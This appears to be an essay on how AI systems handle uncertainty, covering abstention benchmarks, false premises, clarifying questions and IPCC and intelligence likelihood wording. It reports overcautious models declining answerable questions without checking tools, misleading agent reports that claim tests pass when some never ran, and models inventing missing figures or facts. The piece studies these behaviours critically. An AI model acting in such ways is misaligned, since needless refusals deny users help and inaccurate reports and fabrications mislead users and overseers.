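| An event after the training cut-off | "Who won yesterday's by-election?" | Search; if that is impossible, decline and name a source | "I can't search from here, and my information ends in March. The council's website should have the result." |
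| A false premise | "When did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity?" | Correct it and answer the nearest sound question | "He never won it for relativity. He received the 1921 prize, mainly for his work on the photoelectric effect." |
| An ambiguous request | "My dog was prescribed 5 mg/kg of prednisone. How much should I give her?" | Ask | "How much does she weigh? Please also check the dose with your vet, because 5 mg/kg is unusually high." |
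| Unknown to anyone | "What was Shakespeare doing between 1585 and 1592?" | Decline the main question and answer in part | "Nobody knows. Hardly any record of him survives from those years. The story that he was a schoolmaster appeared long after his death." |
| Work left unchecked | An agent has fixed a bug and tried to run the tests. | Report what is done and name the rest | "I fixed the bug, and 40 of the 52 tests pass. I couldn't run the other 12, which need a database I can't reach. Please run them before release." |

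Scope limits come first because ordinary software can often detect them. It can check whether a file opened or a search returned anything, so nobody has to estimate this from the model's behaviour. Users can't see some of these limits. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may cut a very long conversation down to the parts it can process, and that the user may not know which parts remain available to the model. If the user later refers to a budget that was in the removed text, the system should ask for the figure again and explain why.

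The system should check dates before it disputes a premise, since a model may mistake a recent event for one that never happened. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models on questions drawn from pages newer than their training data. Without retrieval, 32.4% of replies denied the premise. The share fell to 13.8% when the models could retrieve documents once, and was 17.5% when they could do so repeatedly. A system that can't search should say that it has no record of the event and that the event may be too recent. In a fast-moving field, the system should also search before it tells a user that a problem is unsolved, because someone may have solved it since the model was trained.

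False premises are harder to catch than missing details. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) reports that models tend to notice gaps but adopt an unsupported premise when they can use it to reach an answer. If so, a model will probably ask for an interest rate that a borrower forgot to give, but will calculate with a rate that is wrong. The dog case in the table, taken mostly from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), may involve both problems. The dog's weight is missing, and the dose is so high that the owner may have misread a label for 5 mg tablets. A model that asks only for the weight could then do the arithmetic correctly and still arrive at an overdose.

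An AI system can answer some ambiguous requests without asking what the user meant. If someone asks for the capital of Georgia, it is quicker to reply "Tbilisi for the country, Atlanta for the US state" than to ask which one they mean. The system should ask when the chance of misreading the request, multiplied by the harm a misreading would do, exceeds the inconvenience of asking. For example, if a mistake would take the user an hour to redo and the question would take a minute to answer, an agent should ask before starting work whenever the chance of a misreading is above one in 60. When one reading is much more likely and a mistake would do little harm, the system can state its assumption and carry on.

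Asking a clarifying question helps only if the system uses the answer well. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations in which a user reveals a task one detail at a time, and gave the models a simulated user who answered clarifying questions. In most conversations, detectors trained on single questions classified the information as sufficient one or two turns too early. A detector trained on the conversations did much better. Between 74% and 88% of its questions came when information was missing, against 54% to 58% for questions asked at random. But the detector didn't reliably help the models complete more tasks, and a perfect one would have raised the success rate by at most 8 more percentage points. Most of the remaining loss came from how the models used the clarification. The detector also did no better than a simple recap of everything the user had said, so a system that has asked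 a question should probably restate the whole task before it acts.

Reports on finished tasks need the same care, because the user usually can't see which checks an agent skipped. Under OpenAI's 2025 document, the model should state which instructions it cannot fulfil and then attempt the rest. For the bug in the table, "I fixed it and the tests pass" would be true of the 40 tests that ran but would mislead the user about the 12 that did not run. A developer can have the software list the completed checks from its own logs, so that the report doesn't depend on the model's account.

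### How often models notice

AbstentionBench is the broadest test of whether models recognise such cases. It combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions in six categories: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, matters of opinion, missing context and unclear intent. Kirichenko and colleagues ran it on 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.1. They counted a reply as an abstention if it withheld a definite answer, expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was wrong with the question. A small Llama model classified the replies and was right on 88% of a sample that people checked.

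The main score was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall was almost perfect on one set of known unknowns and close to zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Model size made almost no difference, even between Llama models with 8 and 405 billion parameters. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall without causing many needless abstentions, so it is an easy first step for any developer.

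In the most cited result, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were trained from and found that the reasoning models' recall in identifying unanswerable questions was 24% lower on average. Recall fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects of the reasoning training. When a problem lacked a necessary number, the reasoning models often made one up. They sometimes expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes a similar gap, in which a model's internal states differ between solvable and unsolvable problems but its replies don't reflect the difference.

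These were early reasoning models, and later evidence is mixed. Ren and colleagues also found that reasoning often weakened a model's recognition of its own limits, but Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, found that GPT-OSS-20B invented less at medium reasoning effort than at low. The 24% figure is a good reason to test whether a reasoning model abstains, but not a good estimate of how a current one will do.

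PhantomBench consists of 62,411 names for things that do not exist. Jung and Gonen made them by recombining parts of real terms and names, as in "Octave of Florian" or "Delta Air train crash", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then asked 23 models either whether the thing exists or what its meaning, date or place is. They counted any reply other than an abstention as a hallucination, meaning that the model made something up.

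Models hallucinated more when asked what an invented term means than when asked whether it exists. Six widely used open models hallucinated in 33.4% of replies to the first question and 16.2% of replies to the second. The gap was larger for Gemini 3.6 Flash, which hallucinated on 41.6% of terms when asked what they mean and about 6.3% when asked whether they exist. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on meaning, at 33.2%. Since these models can often tell that a term is unfamiliar when asked directly, a developer could have the system check that a term exists before explaining it. Jung and Gonen observed that web search often helps chat products make this check, because a search for an invented term finds nothing. They expect it to help less with rare but real terms, which return a few results.

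Some of these hallucinations are more forgivable than others. A doctor would naturally take one of the invented terms, "levamisole dermatitis", to mean a skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole. A model that gives this reading without warning that the term isn't established gets the same mark as one that invents a date for a fictitious battle.

Even a reply that abstains can mislead. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 abstentions by hand and found false or invented information in 11 of them. Mistral 7B, for example, replied that the "Delta Air train crash" was not a widely known accident, then described a different collision, with a date and an airport. Evaluators should therefore check the whole reply, and a system that declines should add only information it has some basis for.

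Newer models do better when the evidence they are given is insufficient. *SAGE-QA* (2026) gave models a passage and a question that the passage might not answer. Frontier models answered 8.5% to 11.3% of the unanswerable questions anyway, compared with 29% to 51% for open models without extra training. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested AI agents on satellite images, using 12 questions that the available evidence could not settle, and ran each model three times. Ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, declined to answer in at least 30 of the 36 runs, while Gemini 3 Flash declined in 5.

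### The cost of declining too often

A common objection to all this is that a system which keeps declining is no use to anyone. Researchers call needless declining over-abstention, and some of the strongest models of late 2026 do a lot of it. *EarthRecord* also contains questions that the agents could have answered by recognising something in the images:

| Model | Declined when evidence was insufficient (of 36 runs) | Declined recognition questions that had an answer |
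|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 | 4.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36 | 29.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 38.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 36 | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 0% |

The three most cautious models correctly declined one more question than Claude Opus 5.5, but they also declined at least seven times as many answerable questions. They usually declined after two or three tool calls, mostly without looking at an image, but typically made five to ten calls when they answered. GPT-6 Astra declined 25 of the recognition questions in all three runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those correctly every time. An agent should have to use the available tools before it can report that the evidence is insufficient.

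Abstaining on an answerable question can be justified, though, because the model may not know the answer. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research, with an option to abstain. In one version the right answer was among the options, and in the other a wrong answer replaced it. When the right answer was included, abstention rates ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra, with three Claude models between 36% and 49%. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average.

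Wilcox and colleagues call abstention in the first version false abstention, but the models had no access to the research papers, and a model that doesn't know a finding can't tell whether the right option is there. The published figures imply that ChatGPT Astra was right about nine times in ten when it chose an answer in the first version, so it may have been declining mostly where it didn't know. Its real weakness was in the second version, where every option was wrong and it still chose one about a quarter of the time.

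Whether caution is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on 867 answerable questions and 213 unanswerable ones. The answerable questions covered well-known facts, less-known facts and reworded items. The unanswerable ones asked about invented things or unsupported connections, or left out a necessary detail. Qwen3-8B declined every unanswerable question but also 36% of the answerable ones. Qwen3.5-9B declined 92% of the unanswerable questions and under 6% of the answerable ones, and it had the highest main score, which counts correct answers and correct abstentions.

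That score treats a wrong answer and a needless abstention as equally bad. Counting them separately changes the picture:

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 297 | 258 | 39 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 419 | 415 | 4 |

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the model that declines too often is better. For a trivia game, where errors are harmless, Qwen3.5-9B is clearly better. Both models' results on the unanswerable questions may be inflated, because a classifier given only the wording could separate these questions from the others with an AUROC of 0.98.

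A model can decline more unanswerable questions without giving users fewer useful answers. In *SAGE-QA*, a Gemini model answered 138 more of the unanswerable questions than a Claude model, yet the two declined answerable questions about equally often. Further training of open models reduced both kinds of error.

Excessive caution does the most visible damage when a system disputes premises. When Wagner told Llama-3.1-8B to point out false assumptions, the share it disputed rose from none to 74%, but it also disputed 57% of sound questions. In one case it objected that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. If a quarter of users' questions contain a false premise, as in CREPE, about 70% of such objections would be misplaced. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found the same trade-off across four benchmarks and several model families.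 Methods that caught more false premises consistently gave worse answers to sound questions, and overall accuracy fell at a realistic mix of sound and false-premise questions. The main cause was a fact-checking step that often rejected premises merely because it could not verify them.

Wagner reduced the problem by giving the instruction only when the hidden states suggested a false premise. Llama then disputed 42% of false premises and 14% of sound ones, so with the same mix of false and sound premises, about half of its objections would be justified. A system without access to hidden states should contradict a user only when it has found evidence against the premise. If it can't confirm the premise but has no evidence against it, it can state the assumption and answer anyway: "Assuming the 2024 rule still applies, you have until 30 June to file."

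## Reporting the strength of evidence separately from likelihood

Many questions fall between those a system can answer and those it should decline, because researchers have studied them without settling them. There may be only a few small trials, or the surveys may disagree. A user who asks such a question needs to know what the evidence suggests and how much of it there is, and a single percentage can't convey both.

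### Two statements of 50%

Suppose a system gives two users a probability of 50%. One asked whether a coin that came up heads in 5,000 of its last 10,000 tosses will land heads next time. The other has migraines and asked whether a plant extract that nobody has tested would help. The system says 50% about the extract only because it has no reason to favour either answer.

New evidence changes these two figures very differently. If the next ten tosses bring eight heads, the estimate for the coin stays at 50%, because ten tosses count for little beside 10,000. If ten patients try the extract and it helps eight of them, the estimate for the next patient rises to 75%. (This assumes that every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible at the start. The estimate after s successes in n cases is then (s + 1)/(n + 2), or 9/12 here.)

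The users' options also differ, because further study can't improve on 50% for the coin, while the migraine patient might sensibly wait for a trial of the extract. Calibration doesn't reveal this difference, since a system can be perfectly calibrated at 50% on both well-studied coins and untested extracts. The system therefore has to describe the evidence separately.

### The IPCC's scales

The IPCC has worked on this problem for over 25 years. According to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the organisation, the IPCC first tried to standardise its wording for its Third Assessment Report, and its three working groups could still choose among several approaches in the Fourth. The rules for the Fifth and Sixth reports come from *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

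Authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of good research support the same conclusion. Authors also rate agreement in the evidence as low, medium or high, which is different from the agreement among a model's repeated answers described earlier. For example, if a model replies ten times out of ten that the trials of a drug conflict, its confidence in that reply is high even though agreement in the evidence is low.

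Authors can combine their ratings of evidence and agreement into a level of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence rises with both, but there is no formula, and two teams may assign different levels to the same ratings. The levels are not probabilities, so "medium confidence" doesn't mean 50%. Authors should present findings with low or very low confidence only in areas of major concern, and should explain why.

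For probabilities there is a separate scale of seven likelihood terms:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely", and authors should choose the most informative term. When they have enough information, they should preferably give a range such as 90–95%, or the whole probability distribution, instead of these terms. The public often interprets the terms differently, as the next section discusses.

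Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. The term suits the coin because there is good reason to put its probability near 50%. The system should say that nobody has tested the extract.

The ratings for evidence and agreement determine what authors report. If evidence is robust and agreement is high, they give either a confidence level or a probability. If only one of these is true, they still give a confidence level or probability if they can, and otherwise report the two ratings, for example "robust evidence, medium agreement". If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only the ratings. The guidance has no explicit rule for three of the nine possible pairs, including medium evidence with medium agreement.

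In the IPCC's vocabulary, a likelihood term that stands alone implies high or very high confidence. A chatbot that adopts this vocabulary therefore can't write "likely" on a hunch, because the word also implies that the evidence is good.

Two other rules also work well for chatbots. Authors may state a finding as fact when the evidence is overwhelming, so a chatbot can give the boiling point of water without a rating. When one finding depends on another, authors should rate them separately. If a tired user asks about iron tablets, the chatbot can say that the tablets very probably help people with iron deficiency, but that it has no evidence about whether the user is deficient.

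### Choosing how precise to be

Mastrandrea and colleagues set out six criteria, labelled A to F, for matching the precision of a statement to what authors know. The examples below, about a town's planned bypass, are invented.

| | What authors know | What they report | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The quantity is ambiguous, or its causes are poorly known or impossible to measure | Evidence and agreement only | Whether the bypass will make the town friendlier |
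| B | The direction of an effect but not its size | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement | It will reduce traffic in the centre by an unknown amount |
| C | The order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement | It will cost tens of millions of pounds |
| D | A range | A probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence | Construction will take three to five years |
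| E | The probability of an event or range | That probability, if confidence is high or very high | The chance of a flood closing it in any year is 5%, based on 80 years of river records |
| F | A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, if confidence is high or very high | Daily traffic has a median forecast of 12,000 vehicles, with a 10% chance of fewer than 9,000 and a 10% chance of more than 16,000 |

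A system that has 80 years of river records but writes only that the road "may flood" withholds a figure that the council could use to decide how high to build. A system can also be too precise, for example by making up a percentage for friendliness.

Authors should describe the extremes of a distribution when they can, because an unlikely outcome may matter more than the central estimate if it would be severe or irreversible. Likewise, a chatbot answering a question about a drug should mention a rare but dangerous side effect.

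### Traceable accounts

Whatever scale authors use, they must also write a traceable account, a passage in the chapter that describes the evidence and agreement behind the finding. It may cover the standards they applied, how they reconciled conflicting results and what they assumed. *Uncertainty* notes that such accounts also help the IPCC's representatives when governments review a report's summary sentence by sentence.

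A language model can write a plausible justification for almost any rating, including one it chose for no good reason, so the justification is useful only if someone can check it. It should identify each study, with its size and result, and list the studies the model left out, with the reasons. Ordinary software can confirm that the model opened the documents it cites, but a person or a second model still has to check that they support the rating.

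### Three small trials of a migraine supplement

In another invented example, a user asks whether a supplement prevents migraine, and the system finds three trials that compared it with a placebo.

| Trial | People | Migraine days per month, compared with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 2.0 fewer |
| B | 60 | 0.1 fewer |
| C | 50 | 0.6 more |

A model with a calculator can easily turn this table into a probability. Assume that half the people in each trial took the placebo, that results varied between people with a standard deviation of 2.6 days, and that nothing else is known about the supplement. A standard method that gives larger trials more weight then puts the chance that the supplement reduces migraine days at all at about 81%. Another standard method, which allows for real differences between the trials, gives 73%. Both figures fall within the range for "likely", which could lead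 to this poor answer:

> "This supplement is likely to prevent migraine. The research puts the chance at about 75%."

The 75% depends heavily on which trials exist. Without trial A, the 81% would fall to 33%, and without trial C it would rise to 95%. The answer also turns "reduces migraine days at all" into "prevents migraine", although the pooled reduction is less than half a day a month.

The IPCC's procedure leads to a different answer:

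1. **State the finding precisely.** The supplement reduces the number of migraine days per month in adults.
2. **Rate the evidence.** Placebo-controlled trials are a good type of evidence, but these three included only 150 people in total. The evidence is limited.
3. **Rate the agreement.** One trial found a clear benefit and two did not. Agreement is low.
4. **Choose the precision.** With limited evidence and low agreement, the system should give neither a confidence level nor a likelihood term. Criterion A fits best. Because the effect could go either way, the system should describe the evidence for each direction.
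5. **Write the account.** The system lists the trials, their sizes and their results.

The system can then put this into ordinary language:

> "Nobody knows yet whether this supplement prevents migraine. I found only three small trials, with 150 people in total. In one, people who took it had two fewer migraine days a month than people on a placebo. The other two found no clear difference. A larger trial could show that it works or that it doesn't."

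The answer gives the number of people and the conflicting results instead of the phrase "limited evidence, low agreement", because a user who has never read an IPCC report would learn more from them. It would be wrong to answer "It's 50-50", which presents ignorance as a measured probability, or "there is no evidence that it works", which leaves out trial A.

A user deciding whether to buy the supplement may reasonably complain that an answer without a probability leaves them to guess one. The IPCC's rules allow likelihoods to be based on expert judgement, so they don't always rule out a number when data are scarce. If the user asks for a figure, the system could explain that its estimate runs from about 33% to 95% depending on which trial it leaves out, which would help the user more than 75% alone.

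### How IPCC authors use the scales

The experts who write IPCC reports don't apply these rules consistently. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed experts who were working on the Sixth Assessment Report and related special reports in 2018. Of the 346 people who opened the survey, many skipped questions. Among physical scientists, 81% reported using the guidance always or very frequently, compared with 53% of social scientists, but only 16 physical scientists answered.

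The experts generally gave higher confidence to findings with more evidence and agreement, as they should, and gave slightly more weight to evidence. But when Kause and colleagues described a finding with low evidence and low agreement, only 12% of the experts declined to assign a confidence level, as the guidance calls for in that case. A model trained to imitate expert reports might also learn to assign confidence levels when it shouldn't.

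The experts also wrote down the ranges of probabilities they thought certain phrases stood for. The table shows how often their ranges fell within the official ones.

| Phrase | Ranges within the official one |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

Even Kause and colleagues slip at one point, giving the range for "very likely" as 66–100%, which belongs to "likely".

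When the phrase included "medium confidence", the experts' estimates moved towards 50%, and they seem to have let doubts about the evidence change the probability. This adjustment is sensible if nobody has made it already. But suppose a climate model gives an outcome a 90% chance, and scientists who don't fully trust the model lower their estimate to 75% and write "likely, medium confidence". A reader who sees "medium confidence" and lowers the figure again, to 60%, has counted the same doubt twice.

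Earlier interviews with IPCC authors, which Kause and colleagues cite, help explain the confusion. Some authors treat confidence and likelihood as interchangeable ways to express how sure they are, with likelihood being the numerical version. Others treat confidence as a separate judgement about the quality of the likelihood estimate. If both groups distrusted a climate model's 90% probability, the first would write "likely" and the second would write "very likely, medium confidence". The guidance partly supports both readings. Authors should use only one of the scales in most cases, which suggests that the scales are alternatives, but they also need high confidence before stating a likelihood, which makes sense only if the two are separate.

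The designers of an AI system should decide whether its stated probabilities already include doubts about the evidence, and tell users which they chose. It is probably safer for the probability to include all of the system's uncertainty, because users act on that number and shouldn't have to adjust it themselves, and because evaluators can test its calibration. The system can then use the statement about evidence to explain what the probability is based on and how easily new research could change it.

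Another criticism is that the IPCC's language is too cautious. In *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019) counted 3,191 confidence and likelihood terms in the Fifth Assessment Report's volume on physical science. In its summary for policymakers, 59% of the confidence ratings were medium or lower, and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". The strongest terms, such as "very high confidence" and "virtually certain", never made up more than 8% in the summaries or the main text of the chapters. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues contrast this tone with the overwhelming scientific consensus that humans are changing the climate. They attribute the caution to the guidance, the complexity of the research and pressure from political disputes.

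The report rarely uses strong terms, but that doesn't mean its authors were underconfident. Authors can state the best-supported findings as fact, without a rating, so a count of ratings leaves out many of the findings they are surest of. To show excessive caution, someone would have to find that statements rated "likely" come true much more often than the authors intended. Likewise, counting a chatbot's hedges isn't enough to tell whether it is too cautious.

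Negotiators can also use a fixed vocabulary to bargain over wording. *Uncertainty* describes the 2021 session at which governments approved the summary of the Sixth Assessment Report's volume on physical science. Saudi Arabia's delegate objected to "unequivocally" and to "dominant", arguing that "dominant" was not an official term. Germany's delegate asked why the report called continued faster warming of the land "virtually certain" instead of stating it as fact. A company that deploys a chatbot may similarly want it to use stronger or weaker words about the company's own products. Written criteria for each term make such changes easier to spot.

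### The Seventh Assessment Report

The 2010 guidance still appears to be in use. IPCC's *Background material* (2026), written by a steering committee for two workshops in February 2026 and not endorsed by the IPCC, cites it as the basis for confidence statements. The treatment of uncertainty could still change, because one of the workshops aimed to recommend ways for systematic reviews to strengthen it. But the report is well under way. Davies (2026) recounts in *IPCC Lead Author Meeting 3* that the team writing the volume on physical science met in Tanzania in November 2026, after outside experts had reviewed its first-order draft.

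Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, who include the first author of the 2010 guidance, argue in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* that confidence statements often rest on expert judgement without a transparent process that others could repeat. For studies of how well climate policies have worked, they recommend basing confidence ratings on systematic reviews, which search for and appraise studies by a fixed method. Reproducible ratings are also easier for software to produce and for an evaluator to check.

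### Medicine and intelligence work

Medicine already has a more explicit method, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluations), which rates the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high, and reviewers lower the rating for serious problems in any of five areas, which IPCC's background document lists as risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias. The migraine trials would lose a level for inconsistency, because their results conflict, and at least one for imprecision, because they are small, leaving low certainty at best. Reviewers would also consider indirectness if the trials included only adults and the user is 15, and they would check whether other trials found no effect and went unpublished.

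A system that answers medical questions could use the five areas as a checklist and tell the user which ones lowered the rating. For example, it could say "the trials were too small" or "the trials tested a different dose" instead of "limited evidence," which could mean either.

Intelligence analysts also separate the two ideas, using "analytic confidence" to mean how well the sources and reasoning support a judgement, not how probable an event is. In January 2025, the CIA said with low confidence that a research-related origin of COVID-19 was more likely than a natural one. The low confidence referred to the evidence, so anyone who took it to mean that a research-related origin was improbable would have had the judgement backwards. To avoid confusion, the analytic standards for US intelligence agencies forbid analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.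 The survey by Kause and colleagues found this kind of confusion, but it didn't test whether separate sentences help.

### One model in place of an author team

IPCC ratings come from teams whose members have different training and can challenge each other. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that each member write down an assessment before the discussion starts. Outside experts then review the draft, and the team must respond to every comment. Davies reports that one chapter of the current draft received more than 4,000 comments.

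A single model has no such colleagues, and asking it for ten ratings doesn't replace them, because it may make the same mistake in all ten. A developer can partly make up for this in several ways.

Often, the best rating of the evidence an AI system can give is one that experts have already made. If a recent systematic review has graded the evidence on a migraine supplement, the system should report that grade and its date, then search for newer trials. It needs to produce its own rating only when no such review exists or when newer trials might change the result.

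When the system itself rates the evidence, it should count studies, not documents. A search may return twelve articles that all describe the same 40-person trial, and a model that treats them as twelve sources will rate the evidence as robust. The system can avoid this by tracing each article to the original study and grouping the articles by study before rating the evidence.

A developer can also have models from different companies rate the same studies without seeing each other's ratings. If one model rates the evidence "limited" and another rates it "robust", the system should find out why before it answers. Agreement between models is less reassuring than agreement between independent experts, because the models were probably trained on much of the same text. Another model can act as the outside reviewer, or a person can when the stakes justify the cost. The reviewer searches for missing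 studies and raises objections that the system must answer in its account.

IPCC's background document states that AI cannot assign confidence or likelihood ratings at all, because these require human judgement and sometimes knowledge that experts have not yet published. It also cites research in which general-purpose models tended to be overconfident and specialised models struggled to reproduce the reasoning behind IPCC ratings. Unpublished knowledge does give human experts an advantage, but the research shows only that the tested models rated evidence poorly. Newer models may do better.

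Developers can test whether their own systems judge the strength of evidence accurately. They can give a model studies that experts rated after its training cut-off, so that it can't have memorised the ratings, and compare its ratings with the experts'. They should record the direction of each error as well as the number of errors, because understating the strength of evidence may lead a user to do unnecessary checking, while overstating it may persuade them to rely on a treatment that doesn't work.

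## Choosing likelihood words that readers and models understand alike

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies reported that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that had worked on the sentence, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planning staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all approved the wording, how likely they had thought an attack was, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

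A chatbot that writes "probably" to millions of people has the same problem, and readers can't casually ask it what odds the word stood for, as they could ask a colleague.

### Kent's table

In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalled drawing up a table of phrases and odds with the help of a colleague, Max Foster. They began with eleven phrases, but these made finer distinctions than the evidence in a typical intelligence report could support, so they started again from the numbers and kept five levels.

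| Phrase | Central figure | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

The table has no phrase for some odds, such as 15%, but Kent's rules for using it are still good advice. He reserved "possible" for events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds analysts had no basis for estimating. He also banned modifiers such as "serious" or "distinct", which suggest odds without specifying them. The untested migraine extract in the previous section is "possible" in this sense.

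Kent also noticed a problem with stacking expressions of likelihood. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, then "we believe it likely" should mean 75% of 75%, or about 56%, which no writer intends. Kent would have used "likely" to express the odds and treated "we believe" as mere politeness. Chatbots often write "I think it's probably", so their designers need a similar rule.

Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that fixed definitions gave language a false precision. They also pointed out that many readers would ignore the definitions, even if writers followed them carefully. Kent conceded this, and later experiments showed that the poets were largely right. He gave up on getting the table printed in every report, and according to an introduction to a later edition of his essay, his efforts to put numbers on such judgements "did not prevail".

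Wark's survey from the same year, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found that some words need less defining than others. Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers what percentage each expression meant. The share of analysts who answered within 10 points of the most common answer was 99% for "almost certainly", 90% for "probably" and 83% for "likely", but only 53% for "possibly" and, thirteen years after the Yugoslavia report, 49% for "serious possibility". Policy officers, who read the reports, consistently took the words to be weaker than the analysts who wrote them did.

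### How the public reads the IPCC's terms

The IPCC printed its definitions in its reports, which Kent could not do. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers follow them. They recruited 223 volunteers, 60% of them students, from the community around the University of Illinois. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report, three for each of the terms "very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and one with "more likely than not". For each sentence, the volunteers used a slider to estimate the probability the authors intended, and the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant.

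Volunteers saw the sentences in one of four formats:

- the sentence alone
- the sentence, with the IPCC's table of definitions available at the click of a button
- the sentence with the IPCC's range printed beside the term
- the sentence with a narrower range printed beside the term, 5 or 10 points wide

The table below gives the share of volunteers in the first two groups whose whole range fitted the IPCC's definition. It also gives the median best estimate with and without a printed range.

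| Term | Range fits, sentence alone | Range fits, table available | Median, no printed range | Median, printed range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 3.1% | 6.0% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | 7.7% | 16.4% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | 9.2% | 23.9% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | 4.6% | 7.5% | 33% | 17% |

The 3.1% for "very likely" is only two people out of 65, and the 6.0% is four out of 67. But this test is very strict, because a volunteer who gave "very likely" a range of 85% to 99% failed it. About two-thirds of both groups gave ranges that fell partly inside the definition. The volunteers' best estimates are a fairer measure, but without a printed range, 53% of them fell outside the IPCC's definitions. A quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70%.

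The low end of the scale was worse. Without printed ranges, the median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The wording of the sentences may partly explain this. Budescu and colleagues had rewritten some of them as double negatives so that each term appeared in the same number of sentences. One, for example, called it unlikely that there "has not been" significant warming. However, they found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

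Printing the range beside the term reduced the share of best estimates that fell outside the definitions from 53% to 41%. When the printed range was narrow, volunteers' own ranges for "very likely" shrank from 23 points to 11. A system can therefore write "likely (80–90%)" where it has good grounds for a narrower estimate and "likely (66–85%)" elsewhere, and readers will notice the difference.

### The same result in 17 languages

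A much larger study followed in 2014, with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages (Budescu, 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). One group could consult the table of definitions, and the other saw a numerical range beside each term. In every sample, people took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

Some of this pull towards the middle is unavoidable. If a term means 95%, a reader can overestimate it by at most 5 points but can underestimate it by far more, so random misreadings alone would lower the average. But they can't explain a median of 33% for "very unlikely". Designers should expect users to read "very likely" as less than 95%, and "very unlikely" as much more than 5%.

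In the 2014 study, printed ranges raised the share of estimates that fitted the definitions from 27% to 40%. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports these figures and explains that the table of definitions had so little effect because people opened it only one time in eight.

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 924 people, using sentences from US intelligence reports and the US intelligence community's scale, whose ranges don't overlap with each other. They measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one. If the official range is 5–20% and a reader answers 1–15%, the ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. The overlap averaged 32% when people saw only the words and 66% when they also saw the range in brackets. Neither a link to a table nor a box that appeared when the reader moved the mouse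 over the term helped much. In a pilot, only 4 of 12 people had noticed the box. A chat product that puts its definitions on a help page will probably do no better.

These experiments can overstate the benefit of printed ranges, because someone who copies the range from the sentence into the answer gets a perfect score. They show that readers notice the numbers and accept them as the authors' meaning, but not that anyone makes a better decision as a result.

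N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft one of the IPCC's summaries, defended its likelihood terms when Verma, Howgego and Padma reported on the 2014 study for SciDev.Net. He said that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and that none had raised a serious objection. But a lack of objections doesn't show that readers understand a term alike. Kent's fellow board members hadn't objected to "serious possibility" either, even though they understood it differently.

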